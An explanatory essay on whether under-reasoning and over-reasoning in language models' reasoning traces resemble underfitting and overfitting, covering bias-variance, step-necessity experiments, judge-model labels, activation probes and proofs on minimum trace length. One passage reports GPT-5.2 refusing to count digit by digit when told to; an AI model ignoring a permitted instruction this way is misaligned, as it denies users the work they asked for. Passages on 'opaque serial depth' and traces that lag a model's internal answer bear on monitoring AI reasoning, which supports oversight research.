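# Under-reasoning and over-reasoning in AI models, and whether they resemble underfitting and overfitting

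## Underfitting, overfitting and reasoning traces

Many current language models write out their reasoning before they answer a question. This text is called the reasoning trace, and it can contain too little or too much reasoning. A model under-reasons when it stops or jumps to a conclusion before doing the steps that a reliable answer needs. It over-reasons, which many papers call overthinking, when it continues after its reasoning is already enough for the correct answer. Sometimes the extra text only uses more tokens, the word fragments in which models read and write, but sometimes the model changes a correct answer to a wrong one.

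Some researchers compare under-reasoning and over-reasoning with underfitting and overfitting, the two standard ways a statistical predictor goes wrong. They are similar on the surface because in both cases the best result lies between two extremes. Whether the similarity goes deeper depends on what underfitting and overfitting are.

### Thirty temperatures and a curve

In supervised learning, a program builds a predictor from training data, which are examples with known answers. Developers then evaluate the predictor on test data, which are examples from the same source that were not used in training.

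In *Homo Heuristicus*, Gigerenzer and Brighton (2009) drew random samples of 30 observations from London's mean daily temperatures for 2000 and fitted polynomial curves to each sample. A polynomial of degree 1 is a straight line, and each further degree allows the curve one more bend. As the degree increased, the curves fit the 30 sampled observations more closely, but their error on observations outside the sample fell until degree 4 and then rose.

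A straight line underfits these data. It cannot rise towards summer and then fall, so it fits both the sampled days and the other days badly. A curve of degree 12 overfits because it has enough bends to follow accidents of the sample, such as one warm day in February. Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018) write in *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off* that an underfitted predictor has a large error on the training data, while an overfitted one has a small training error but a large error on new examples. A bad test result therefore shows overfitting only when the training result is good.

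### Bias and variance

The usual explanation of the U rests on a short piece of algebra. Suppose the same learning procedure runs many times, each time on a fresh sample, and each run yields its own prediction $\hat{y}$ for one particular day whose true value is $y$. Let $m$ be the average of all these predictions. The bias is $m - y$, the error that remains after averaging. The variance is the average squared distance of the single predictions from $m$. Now split the error of one prediction into $(\hat{y} - m) + (m - y)$, square it, and average over the runs. The cross term vanishes, because $\hat{y} - m$ averages to zero, and what remains is

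$$\mathbb{E}[(\hat{y}-y)^2] = (m-y)^2 + \mathbb{E}[(\hat{y}-m)^2].$$

Real observations also carry random noise, which no predictor can foresee, and this adds a third term:

expected squared error = bias² + variance + irreducible noise.

The table compares three predictors when the true value is 10 and there is no noise. The last column gives the error after averaging nine independent predictions, which divides the variance by nine and leaves the bias unchanged.

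| Predictor | Bias | Standard deviation | Expected squared error | Error after averaging nine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always outputs 7 | −3 | 0 | 9 + 0 = 9 | 9 |
| Slightly off, some scatter | 1 | 2 | 1 + 4 = 5 | about 1.4 |
| Right on average, wide scatter | 0 | 3 | 0 + 9 = 9 | 1 |

The constant predictor and the unbiased one have the same error, but the first errs through bias and the second through variance, so averaging many predictions removes only the second one's error. For a single prediction, the slightly biased predictor beats both. Gigerenzer and Brighton show with curves that some bias can improve prediction. When the true pattern was a degree-3 polynomial and each sample had 30 noisy observations, a degree-2 curve predicted better than a degree-10 curve, even though the degree-2 curve can never match the pattern. The degree-10 curve matches it on average but varies too much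 from sample to sample.

In many learning methods, variance rises as bias falls, but the algebra doesn't require this, and very large models can be exceptions. Belkin and colleagues trained predictors with increasing numbers of adjustable parameters on 10,000 images of handwritten digits. Test error first fell, then rose to a peak at about 10,000 parameters, where the predictor could first fit every training image exactly, and then fell below its earlier minimum. This pattern is called double descent. Past the peak, many functions fit the training data perfectly, and a training procedure that picks a smooth one can bring the variance back down, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains. The bias-variance decomposition still holds there, but test error doesn't always follow a U-shaped curve.

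### Traces, sampling and budgets

A language model produces text one token at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software picks one at random according to those probabilities, which is called sampling. A different pick early on can change everything after it, so the same model may answer the same question correctly in one run and incorrectly in the next. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) sampled at least 30 answers to each question, using a different random seed for each answer, to measure this variation.

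The Decoder's *AI reasoning models think harder on easy problems than hard ones* uses the example question "What is 17 × 24?" A reasoning trace might calculate 17 × 20 = 340 and 17 × 4 = 68, then add them to get 408. Later tokens depend on earlier ones, so writing out steps can help, but an error in one step can also make the answer wrong. The trace may not record all the computation behind the answer, since much of it happens inside the network between tokens.

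Long traces result in large part from reinforcement learning that rewards correct answers. In a typical setup, the model generates many traces for a problem with a known solution, a checker compares each final answer with that solution, and training then makes the successful traces more likely. If the reward depends only on the final answer, it doesn't specify how long a trace should be, so the model learns whatever length happened to accompany correct answers during training.

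Users and developers can also set a reasoning budget, which is either a limit or an effort setting. *Do LLMs Really Need 10+ Thoughts* (2025) tested the Qwen3 models in both thinking and non-thinking modes. It capped thinking models at about 8,000 tokens, or 16,000 for the more complex questions about dates and times, and the non-thinking mode at 2,000. Two traces written under the same cap can still differ a good deal in length.

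### Where the comparison came from

Accuracy often rises, peaks and then declines as reasoning gets longer, according to the survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026). Turned upside down, this curve looks like the test error of the London polynomials. The idea that extra thinking can do harm in the way that extra parameters can is older than reasoning models.

In 2009 Gigerenzer and Brighton argued that there is often a point beyond which more information or computation lowers accuracy, even when it takes no extra effort. They were disputing a common view of human judgment, the accuracy–effort trade-off, which holds that more thought always helps and that people stop only because thinking takes effort. Their main example is a rule called take-the-best. To judge which of two cities is larger, a person using the rule goes through the available cues in order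 of reliability (such as whether the city has a team in the top football league), stops at the first cue on which the cities differ, and picks the city it favors. Across 20 prediction tasks, take-the-best looked up 2.4 cues on average, against 7.7 for multiple regression, which weighs all of them. Take-the-best was more accurate on new cases, even though regression fitted the known cases better.

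They then compared take-the-best with a more elaborate version of itself in two artificial environments where the truth was known. Each version did better in one environment, and the difference came almost entirely from variance. This supports a link between simple thinking and low variance, but the variance here was across the limited samples of cases from which both versions had to learn the order of the cues. Take-the-best benefited from estimating less from scarce data, which is different from deliberating less over a question whose facts are all available. They do list some benefits of deliberating less, such as expert golfers putting better with three seconds than with all the time they want, but they warn that the various effects have different explanations.

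*Algorithms to Live By*, a popular 2016 book by Brian Christian and the cognitive scientist Tom Griffiths, explicitly extends the idea of overfitting from model complexity to thinking time. In the seventh chapter, "Overfitting: When to Think Less", they fit formulas with one, two and nine factors to survey data on life satisfaction after marriage. If someone repeated the survey with other people, the simpler formulas would hardly change, while the nine-factor one would change greatly. In the extracts collected in FoAM's reading notes on the book, Christian and Griffiths argue that a person who takes longer over a decision will consider more factors, hypotheticals, and pros and cons, and so risks overfitting. They recommend a human version of early stopping, the practice of halting a training run before the predictor has fitted its data as closely as it can.

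But the chapter says that someone who has all the facts, free of error, and can directly assess what matters should "think long and hard". Mathematics problems, which are often used to test language models' reasoning, come close to that case. Read literally, the chapter gives no reason to expect that a model will overfit by thinking longer about one.

The chapter opens with Charles Darwin's list of reasons for and against marrying. In *Algorithms and Everyday Life*, a review of the book, the computer scientist Ernest Davis (2016) objected that overfitting "has nothing to do with choosing an action". Overfitting is a fault in fitting an explanation to data and then predicting from it, he argued, and Darwin was not fitting any data. Davis also pointed out that some remedies for overfitting involve more thinking, such as building a decision tree and then pruning it. His point about data seems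 right, and it also applies to language models, because a model working through 17 × 24 is not obviously fitting data either.

The vocabulary for language models developed separately. Chiang and Lee (2024), in *Over-Reasoning and Redundant Calculation of Large Language Models*, used "over-reasoning" for models that calculate even when the question already states the answer. Their definition of redundancy, information that an accurate answer does not require, does not mention fitting. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) describes later work on "overthinking" in models like OpenAI's o1, and then on "underthinking", which meant giving up lines of reasoning too early and can occur even in a very long trace. Su, Healey and colleagues (2025), in *Between Underthinking and Overthinking*, treated the two as opposite errors in matching reasoning length to problem difficulty. Gan, Hao and Liu (2026),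 in *Why Does Reasoning Length Converge?*, made the statistical comparison formal by deriving a best reasoning length from a trade-off between underfitting and overfitting.

### What the analogy has to specify

Trace length is the obvious counterpart to model complexity in an analogy with overfitting, but research on double descent gives reason to doubt obvious measures of complexity. Jeffares and van der Schaar (2025), in *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable*, note that the second descent appears when researchers measure complexity by counting parameters, which may be a poor measure. *Classical Statistical (In-Sample) Intuitions Don't Generalize Well* (2024) reports that in several of the simpler cases, the curve becomes an ordinary U when the horizontal axis shows how many parameters a model effectively uses on new inputs. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning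 is Not So Mysterious or Different*, fitted polynomials of degree 15 under a penalty that grows with the degree of each term. They predicted as well as or better than both degree-2 polynomials and unpenalized degree-15 polynomials at every sample size he tried, so the number of available terms was a poor guide to overfitting. Similarly, a trace of 10,000 tokens could be one long calculation in which every step matters, or a short one that the model repeats nine times. It is therefore unclear whether complexity should be measured in tokens, steps, separate approaches, or something else.

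The comparison also depends on what counts as the training data. The overfitted curve copies chance variations in the 30 temperatures. For a reasoning model, the candidates include the problems used in its reinforcement learning, the wording of the current question, and the steps it has already written. Each implies a different source of error. If a trace overfits the question, irrelevant details in the wording should cause errors, whereas if it overfits its own earlier steps, an early slip should cause them.

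A harder problem for the analogy is that a reasoning trace has no obvious counterpart to unseen data. A model overfits when its error is low on the examples it was trained on but high on new ones. The distinction between these two errors matters for double descent as well. *Classical Statistical (In-Sample) Intuitions Don't Generalize Well* points out that double descent appears only in the error on new inputs. A single trace answers a single question, so it is unclear what its training error would be or which new cases it should do badly on.

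Bias and variance are averages, so researchers must choose what to average over. In the classical setting, they average over repeated training runs, each with new data or a new random starting point. This mixes several sources of randomness, and *Understanding Double Descent Requires a Fine-Grained Bias-Variance Decomposition* (2020) shows that the error peak makes sense only after one separates them. Hägele and colleagues instead keep one trained model fixed and average over its sampled answers and, on some tests, over the worked examples in the prompt.

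The same errors can count as bias or as variance, depending on whether we average over repeated answers from one model or over training runs. Suppose the true answer is 10, and half of all training runs produce a model that always outputs 7, while the other half produce one that always outputs 13. Averaged over repeated answers from either model, the squared bias is 9 and the variance is 0. Averaged over training runs, the bias is 0 and the variance is 9. A comparison of under-reasoning to bias and over-reasoning to variance therefore needs to specify which average it uses.

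## How to tell whether a reasoning step is necessary

A researcher can't tell whether a model under-reasoned or over-reasoned in a trace without deciding which steps were necessary. A step can be necessary in at least three senses. It is causally necessary if the model would be less likely to reach the right answer without it, logically necessary if the written argument would have a gap without it, and necessary for a reader if the reader could not check the answer without it.

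These senses can disagree even on a small sum. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Sufficiency and Necessity Improves Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, use the question "Compute 99² + 99 + 1 in your head", from the grade-school problem set GSM8K. A model might write:

1. Squaring 99 is awkward, so look for a common factor.
2. 99² + 99 = 99 × 100.
3. 99 × 100 = 9,900.
4. 9,900 + 1 = 9,901.
5. Check: 99² = 9,801, and 9,801 + 99 + 1 = 9,901.

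Lines 2 to 4 are a complete argument, so line 1 is not logically necessary. It may still be causally necessary for a weak model, which might otherwise try to square 99 and make a mistake. Line 3 is part of the argument, but a strong model could probably go straight from line 2 to 9,901. Line 5 comes after the answer and adds nothing to the argument, but a reader who does not see why 99² + 99 equals 99 × 100 can use it to confirm the result.

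Under-reasoning and over-reasoning are failures of the model, so they depend on whether a step is causally necessary. Line 5 is not, so it is over-reasoning in this trace, even if a reader finds it useful. The habit of checking may still be worth having, because the model might make a mistake at line 3 in another run.

### Replacing a step and regenerating the rest

Finding out which steps in a trace the model needed takes an experiment, because reading the trace isn't enough. Yu and colleagues base their experiment on two quantities from Judea Pearl's theory of causation.

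The probability of sufficiency applies to the whole trace. It is the chance that a model that would otherwise have answered wrongly would have answered correctly if given the trace. In practice, it is set to 1 if the trace leads to the right answer and 0 otherwise.

The probability of necessity applies to a single step. Given that the trace led to the right answer, it is the chance that the answer would have been wrong if a different step had stood in that place and the model had written the rest anew. Let $S$ be the original trace, $S'$ the trace with step $s_t$ replaced and everything after it regenerated, and $y$ the correct answer. The two quantities combine into the probability that the original succeeds and the altered version fails:

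$$\text{PNS}(s_t) = P(A_S = y,\; A_{S'} \neq y).$$

If the original trace always yields $y$, this reduces to $1 - P(A_{S'} = y)$, which the experimenter can estimate by sampling.

To score line 2 of the trace above, the procedure keeps line 1 and has a model replace line 2 with a step that has a different meaning, such as 99² = 9,801. The model then continues from the replacement to an answer, several times. A second model, the validator, scores each new trace, and the score of line 2 is one minus the average of those scores. If nine of ten continuations pass, line 2 scores 0.1. The procedure works through the trace in order, keeps each step whose score exceeds a threshold, and drops the others.

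A low score therefore means that the model reached the answer without the step by using another method. Factoring scores low here because squaring also works. If a trace contains both methods, each could score low because the other is available, even though the model needs one of them.

Some details also make the score harder to interpret. The validator assesses coherence and logic as well as the final answer, so a score meant to measure causal necessity also partly reflects logical necessity. In some runs, Qwen-2.5-72B-Instruct continued traces written by QwQ-32B-Preview, so the score reflects what Qwen-2.5-72B-Instruct can do without the step. The formal definition requires an incorrect replacement, but the model's instructions require only a different one. For line 5, a faulty check as the replacement may lead the model to abandon a correct answer, while a harmless remark changes nothing.

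### Does the answer key explain the gain?

On GSM8K, the procedure cut the traces of Qwen-2.5-72B-Instruct from an average of 113.8 tokens to 26.6 (counted by splitting the text at spaces), and accuracy rose from 90.0% to 97.0%. On AIME, a set of competition problems, the same model's traces shrank only from 531.3 to 522.7 tokens. The procedure prunes only traces that reach the right answer, and on AIME only 16.7% did, so the small reduction doesn't show that hard problems leave little to prune. With traces from DeepSeek-R1, which solved 79.2% of the AIME problems, the procedure removed almost half the text.

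That same condition makes the rise in accuracy puzzling. The published algorithm takes the correct answer as an input and prunes a trace only if the trace reaches that answer. Deleting steps from traces that are already right cannot increase the share of right ones. Yu and colleagues write about improving sufficiency before pruning, but the algorithm has no step that repairs a wrong trace. Whatever repaired the wrong traces had access to the correct answers, which someone with a new question does not have.

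Their fine-tuning experiment is closer to that person's situation. They fine-tuned three small reasoning models on 1,229 traces, once with the original traces and once with the pruned versions, then had the models solve test questions on their own. The table shows accuracy on GSM8K, with average tokens in parentheses.

| Model | No further training | Trained on original traces | Trained on pruned traces |
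|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 77.9% (332) | 83.4% (621) | 84.2% (328) |
| DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview | 87.5% (716) | 86.1% (605) | 86.2% (395) |
| Phi-4-mini-reasoning | 92.6% (783) | 89.8% (567) | 92.4% (517) |

Pruning added 0.8, 0.1 and 2.6 points over the original traces, well short of seven points. On the harder MATH-500 problems, the difference ranged from a loss of 3.4 points to a gain of 26.9, but most of the 26.9-point gain arose because training on the original traces had lowered Phi-4-mini's accuracy from 85.8% to 59.8%.

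Prompting gave a larger improvement on GSM8K. Yu and colleagues showed Qwen-2.5-72B-Instruct three examples of traces before and after pruning. It then answered 99.5% of the questions correctly, compared with 93.6% with ordinary worked examples. The model had no answer key for these questions, so the key can't fully explain the improvement. However, the prompt also told the model to be accurate and not to skip necessary steps, so the examples were not the only change. On MATH-500, accuracy fell from 84.0% to 81.2%. I think the savings in length are well supported, but there is only weak evidence that unnecessary steps were causing the errors.

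### Different tests pick out different steps

A test that needs less compute stops the trace after a given step and makes the model answer at once. Researchers also use this test to look for a sufficient prefix, an opening part of the trace that is enough for the right answer. *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025) compared it with regeneration on 20 traces that a 14-billion-parameter model wrote for ten hard math problems. When the model had to answer at once, calculations shifted its answers more than any other kind of sentence. But sentences that set out a plan or expressed doubt and backtracked had more influence than calculations when the model regenerated the rest of the trace.

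The likely reason is that a calculation brings the model closer to the answer, but the model would often have done it anyway once it had a plan. Line 1 of the 99² trace barely helps a model that must answer immediately, but it may determine whether the model factors or squares.

Regeneration can make a necessary step look dispensable, because a model often writes the removed idea again a few lines later. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) therefore resample until the idea stays out of the trace before measuring the effect on the answer. They also found that, in scenarios where a model had to choose an action, handwritten insertions changed its behavior less than sentences it might have written itself. Artificial edits can therefore make a step look less important than it is.

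Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, address the problem of redundant routes by testing each step twice. They slightly alter the numbers in a step, ask the model for its answer right afterwards, and record how far this changes the probability of the answer that the full trace gives. They do this once with the earlier steps intact, which tests necessity, and once with the numbers in the earlier steps altered as well, which tests whether the step is sufficient without their support. The True-Thinking Score is the average size of the two changes:

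$$\text{TTS} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(|\Delta_{\text{earlier steps intact}}| + |\Delta_{\text{earlier steps altered}}|\right).$$

Suppose altering line 5 lowers the probability of 9,901 from 0.99 to 0.98 when lines 1 to 4 are intact, but from 0.70 to 0.10 when they contain errors. The score is the average of the two drops, (0.01 + 0.60)/2 = 0.305. The check was redundant in this trace, but the model does use it when the earlier lines contain errors.

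Zhao and colleagues call a step decorative if it scores 0.005 or less. On MATH, a set of competition problems, nearly 60% of Qwen3.6-35B's steps were decorative, as were about 35% of Kimi-K2.6's and nearly 30% of Nemotron3-Super-120B's. Most of these steps were intermediate calculations. This test also makes the model answer immediately, so it may score plans too low.

Low scores for single steps don't guarantee that a model can do without all of them together, so Zhao and colleagues tried removing them. Nemotron3-Super-120B kept most of its accuracy without the lowest-scoring half of its steps, but lost accuracy quickly without the highest-scoring ones. They also trained a smaller Nemotron model on 300 pruned traces, after which it averaged 488 tokens on MATH instead of 732, with accuracy unchanged at 88%. (The paper calls this a 66% reduction, but it is a third: 488 is about 66% of 732.)

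Deleting steps without such a test can make a model less accurate. In *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations* (2025), accuracy fell steadily as the researchers deleted more steps from the training traces, until the model did no better than before training. Its responses also became much shorter, which may explain part of the drop in accuracy.

### Labels from a judge model

All these experiments need many extra samples for each trace. Having another model read the trace and label it takes less compute. Because the judge sees only the text, its labels are evidence about which steps are logically necessary and which a reader needs, but only indirect evidence about which steps the model needed.

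Nyandwi, Mathur and colleagues (2026), in *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive*, had GPT-4o label 15,282 traces from 15 models on six benchmarks, three of them with images. GPT-4o was given the question, the correct answer and the model's full output, and marked a "shortcut" when a trace reached its conclusion without necessary reasoning or calculation. It also labeled each trace concise if it had the necessary steps at an appropriate length, verbose if it was needlessly long or repetitive, and insufficient if steps were missing. These last three labels come close to measuring under-reasoning and over-reasoning directly, but each trace gets only one of them, even though it can skip one step and repeat another.

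Three other judge models agreed with GPT-4o on 84% to 89% of the labels for a sample of math traces. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement expected by chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was only 0.46 to 0.56. A manual check of 120 traces found higher agreement, 95.1% with a kappa of 0.902, but it covered six focal behaviors and not the shortcut or length labels.

To see which labels go with correct answers, Nyandwi and colleagues took the accuracy of traces with a label and subtracted the accuracy of traces without it. They call the difference Behavioral Lift. These are some of their results for text-only questions:

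| Label | Accuracy with it | Accuracy without it | Lift (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the right domain knowledge | 90.8% | 10.5% | +80.3 |
| Confidence matches the strength of the reasoning | 99.6% | 20.0% | +79.6 |
| Corrects itself | 71.3% | 58.9% | +12.4 |
| Tests alternative hypotheses | 62.7% | 61.7% | +1.0 |
| Expresses uncertainty | 51.4% | 65.3% | −13.9 |
| Shortcut | 23.1% | 72.2% | −49.1 |

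On questions with images, shortcuts had a lift of −36.3 points. Models trained for long reasoning corrected themselves, tested hypotheses and expressed uncertainty far more often than the comparison models, but the labels for these behaviors were weak predictors of whether an answer was right.

The largest numbers are probably due partly to hindsight. GPT-4o was given the correct answer, and it described confidence as well matched in only 0.6% of the incorrect text traces. A missing step is also easier to notice, and to call necessary, when the answer is known to be wrong.

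Difficulty is another explanation, since hard questions may lead to both skipped steps and wrong answers. To control for it, Nyandwi and colleagues compared eight traces by the same model on each of 250 math problems. For the thinking version of Qwen3-4B, well-matched confidence had an advantage of 31 points, self-correction 27, and expressed uncertainty about 1. They report this comparison for nine behaviors but not for shortcuts, so part of the 49-point gap may come from harder questions.

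They also used prompts to change the behavior. When they told Qwen3-4B to express doubt at every step, its accuracy on MATH-500 fell from 84.8% to 80.2%. When they instead asked for suitable knowledge, well-matched confidence and attention to missing information, it rose to 90.6%. Each prompt changed several features of the traces at once, so the results don't isolate the effect of any one feature.

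LogiQA2, a test of logical reasoning, was an exception to the general pattern. The ordinary models took shortcuts in 34.2% of their traces, compared with 20.3% for the reasoning models, but the ordinary models were more accurate (58.4% compared with 54.1%). At least some of the steps that the judge found missing were ones the ordinary models did not need to write out.

### What the text leaves out

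A judge can tell only that a step is missing from the text. The model may still have done the computation inside the network. If a model writes 9,901 immediately after line 2, it may have computed 9,900 internally, or the sum may have appeared in its training data.

In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) looked for a model's answer in its internal activations before the answer appeared in the text. They trained probes, which are small classifiers, to predict the model's final multiple-choice answer from those activations. They also used a separate monitor model to check whether the text of the same unfinished trace had reached an answer yet. They ran both on DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B.

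On MMLU-Redux, where most questions require recall, the probes were accurate from the start of the trace, long before the monitor could identify the answer. On GPQA-Diamond, which has graduate-level science questions, the probes and the monitor both started near chance and improved gradually. Boppana and colleagues measured the difference in how fast the probe and the monitor improved during the trace. For DeepSeek-R1, it was 0.417 on MMLU-Redux and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. The contrast was weaker for GPT-OSS, at 0.435 and 0.227.

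A probe predicts the answer the model will give, whether right or wrong, so an early prediction does not prove that the rest of the trace was useless. But stopping the models as soon as the probe was confident saved up to 80% of the tokens on MMLU-Redux and 30% on GPQA-Diamond at similar accuracy. Backtracking and sudden realizations occurred almost only in traces where the probes also registered a large change, so at least some of the visible hesitation was genuine.

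Model size also mattered. On the same MMLU-Redux questions, the probes could decode the answer early in the full DeepSeek-R1's trace, but in a 1.5-billion-parameter version their accuracy rose sharply only in the second half. The same written steps may therefore be necessary for a small model and superfluous for a large one. This is another reason to doubt trace length as the measure of complexity in the overfitting analogy, since two models can write equally long traces but need different amounts of them to reach the answer.

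More words do not necessarily mean more reasoning. *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?* (Wang and Reid, 2026) compared pairs of traces in which the same model followed the same plan for the same question, but one trace was at least 1.5 times as long as the other. Across 13 independently trained reasoning models, the longer traces were half a percentage point less accurate on MATH-500. Extra text did help some other models, where it tended to contain checks, such as putting the answer back into the problem. Restating a step in more words made no difference.

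In another experiment, Wang and Reid replaced the numbers in traces with placeholders so that a model could not copy the answer. Wordier traces then helped more, but filler text of the same length gave none of the benefit. However, they cite earlier work in which specially trained models learned to use meaningless tokens for extra computation. In such a case, the model needs the tokens even though their content doesn't matter.

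### The answer line in corruption tests

Many studies test whether a model uses its written steps by adding errors to some of them and checking whether accuracy falls. *The Last Word Often Wins* (Garcia, 2026) describes a flaw in this method. Garcia gave Qwen 2.5-3B finished solutions to GSM8K problems and asked for the answer. Errors in the first or middle third of a solution made almost no difference, but errors in the last third cut accuracy from 97% to 21%, as if all the important reasoning happened at the end.

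However, the solutions ended with a line such as "The answer is 24", and the errors had changed that line too. When Garcia removed it and kept the rest of the reasoning, errors in the last third lowered accuracy only from 96% to 92%. With the line restored, accuracy was 95% when only the steps were wrong and 40% when only the answer line was wrong, so the model was mostly copying the stated answer. The steps still had some influence, because accuracy was only 2% when the steps and the answer line were both wrong.

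Larger models copied much less often. Phi-4, with 14 billion parameters, followed a wrong answer line in 30% of cases, and Qwen 2.5-32B did so in 1%. The tests also cover only how a model reads a finished trace, which may differ from how it uses a trace while writing it. Garcia found that when the models generated their own traces, they committed to an answer early in fewer than 5% of cases.

The procedure of Yu and colleagues largely avoids this flaw because the model writes a new ending after each replacement. The True-Thinking Score is more exposed to it. Zhao and colleagues report that later steps score higher on average, which could be because those steps contribute more to the reasoning or because they are more likely to state the answer.

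Garcia found the opposite pattern on artificial problems whose solutions did not restate the answer at the end. Errors in the first third cut Phi-3-mini's accuracy from 80% to 3%, while errors in the last third had no clear effect. He recommends that researchers measure how often a model can answer from the question alone, record where each trace states its answer, and test every position before concluding that a step matters.

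## Traces that skip necessary steps

Experiments that remove or replace steps can show what one model needed in one trace. For some problems, researchers have proved that any model of a certain design needs at least a certain number of written steps. This minimum comes from how a transformer, the network design behind current language models, does its calculations.

A transformer passes each token through a fixed stack of layers, and each layer works on the results of the layer below. This limits how many sequential operations the model can perform before it outputs its next token. A longer input gives the model more to compute in parallel, but it doesn't add layers. Suppose that each of a thousand lockers contains the number of another locker, and a model has to work out which locker someone reaches after following the numbers 500 times. Each hop depends on the one before. If the model must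 answer at once, it has a single pass through its layers for all 500 hops, but writing down the number of each locker along the way gives it a new pass for every hop.

*Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) defines opaque serial depth as the length of the longest computation a model can do without interpretable intermediate steps, such as a written trace. It gives upper bounds for Google's Gemma 3 models. Redwood Research's *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (2026) proposes a related measure and finds that, across models with public parameters, this measure mostly follows the number of layers and has grown slowly in recent years. Newer models therefore still have to write out long serial computations.

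### What the proofs show

*Reasoning About Reasoning* (Tomlinson, Schnabel and colleagues, 2026) summarizes the earlier theory. Merrill and Sabharwal (2024) proved that if an algorithm solves a problem in some number of steps, a transformer can solve it by writing at most that many tokens. Li, Liu, Zhou and Ma (2024) proved that a transformer can solve only problems that shallow circuits can solve if its traces are very short, with a length that grows only with the logarithm of the input's length.

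*Ceiling of a Task* (2026) extends this to models that have already been trained, by any method. Without the content of its trace, a transformer can't be more accurate on a task than the best shallow circuit. A trace can raise accuracy above that limit only if later tokens depend on earlier ones in a chain of steps that grows with the length of the input, which padding doesn't provide.

Tomlinson and colleagues prove a minimum for the very simple task of deciding whether a string of zeros and ones contains more ones than zeros. They use a simplified model of a transformer. Wherever the string is cut into a left and a right part, only two things can cross the cut when the model produces one token: a summary of the left part, a few bits long and made without knowledge of the right part, and a few individual digits that the model looks up.

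Suppose the left part has 100 digits and the summary has three bits. The left part can contain anywhere from 0 to 100 ones, but there are only eight possible summaries, so some left parts with different counts must share a summary. Say that two of them contain 47 and 52 ones. Now attach the same right part to both, with 100 digits of which 51 are ones. The totals are 98 and 103 out of 200, so the correct answers are "no" and "yes". But the model has the same information in both cases, so it must get one of them wrong. (The proof also arranges the digits so that looking up a few of them doesn't help.)

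Writing tokens lets the model carry more information forward. For example, it can keep a running count, so that each new token depends only on the last count and the next digit. Tomlinson and colleagues prove that the number of tokens must grow at least in proportion to the length of the string. With fewer tokens, they can construct two strings that have different correct answers but lead the model to the same trace and the same answer. They prove similar minimums for finding a path through a network and for finding two numbers in a list that match a third. The locker problem needs only about as many tokens as there are hops, however many lockers there are.

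These minimum trace lengths depend on how the theory simplifies a transformer. In the model Tomlinson and colleagues use, a transformer needs no trace to decide whether its input has an odd or even number of ones. In a different simplified model that they cite, the trace for the same task must grow in proportion to the length of the input.

Proofs about growth can also say very little about inputs of ordinary size. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) describes a theorem on problems like the lockers, which applies to a transformer with $L$ layers and $H$ attention heads of dimension $d$ and precision $p$ when

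$$H \times d \times p \le n^{2^{-4L}},$$

where $n$ is the length of the prompt. With 32 heads of dimension 128, 16-bit precision and only two layers, the left side is $2^{16}$, so the theorem applies only to prompts of at least $2^{4096}$ tokens. Whether real models run into such limits is therefore a matter for experiments.

Tomlinson and colleagues tested GPT-5.2 on their three problems with inputs of up to about 100 items. With reasoning switched off, its accuracy fell to chance as the inputs grew. With reasoning on, it was nearly perfect at every effort setting, and the number of reasoning tokens grew roughly in proportion to input size. On easier tasks, such as finding the largest number in a list, it was nearly perfect even without reasoning.

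They then switched off the internal reasoning and asked for visible reasoning of a fixed length. On the network and matching problems, 50 or 100 words recovered only part of the lost accuracy on the larger inputs, while 200 words were enough. But on the counting problem, GPT-5.2 often refused to count digit by digit or went straight to a wrong total, even when the prompt told it to count. It could almost certainly have counted the digits, since it solved the same problem with its internal reasoning on.

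### A threshold for each question

For most questions, no one has proved how many steps are needed, so Lee, Che and Peng (2025) estimated the minimum by experiment in *How Well do LLMs Compress Their Own Chain-of-Thought?* They gave five models from 2024 the same mathematics questions with 31 different instructions, such as "think step-by-step", "be concise", "only use numbers or equations", "do not use proper grammar", and limits on words, letters, tokens or steps. Some instructions led to responses of a few tokens, and others to responses of several hundred.

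For each question and model, they looked for a response length below which answers were wrong and above which answers were right, and called it the question's token complexity. On one competition problem, this threshold was about 53 tokens for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With two exceptions, its longer responses were right and its shorter ones were wrong. Across all models and three sets of questions, the best threshold for each question correctly sorted 90% to 97% of responses into right and wrong.

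The thresholds are probably less sharp than this suggests. Lee and colleagues fitted each threshold to the same 31 responses they used to score it, so the figure is a training result, and they give no test result. A question that a model always gets right, or always gets wrong, also fits some threshold perfectly. The finding does show that very short responses usually fail on questions that the same model can solve with longer ones.

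The threshold depends on both the question and the model. On GSM8K, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku were almost equally accurate when they reasoned step by step (97% and 95%), but Sonnet's average threshold was 17.9 tokens and Haiku's was 42.4.

A short trace may also be long enough. On a set of harder mathematics questions, GPT-4o was right 42% of the time when it gave only an answer and 81% of the time when it reasoned step by step, using 586 tokens on average. When it ignored proper grammar, it used 189 tokens and was still right 79% of the time. Lee and colleagues estimate that it could reach its best accuracy with an average of 121 tokens if each response were exactly as long as its question required.

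A trace's length is only a proxy for the reasoning steps it contains. A model told to use ten words leaves out reasoning as well as words, but Wang and Reid found that restating a step at greater length doesn't help.

### Short traces and unsupported jumps

Under-reasoning takes at least three forms. A trace can be too short overall, it can be long but jump to a conclusion at one point, or it can drop a promising line of reasoning before finishing it. Researchers have used the word "underthinking" for more than one of these. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) uses it for reasoning that is abnormally short or missing.

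*Hop, Skip, and Overthink* (2025) examines questions that require several facts in succession, such as where the director of a certain film was born. It compares the number of steps in the trace with the number of facts required, and labels a trace as underthinking if it skips an essential step, even when the answer is right. But a model that knows who the director is may not need to write the name.

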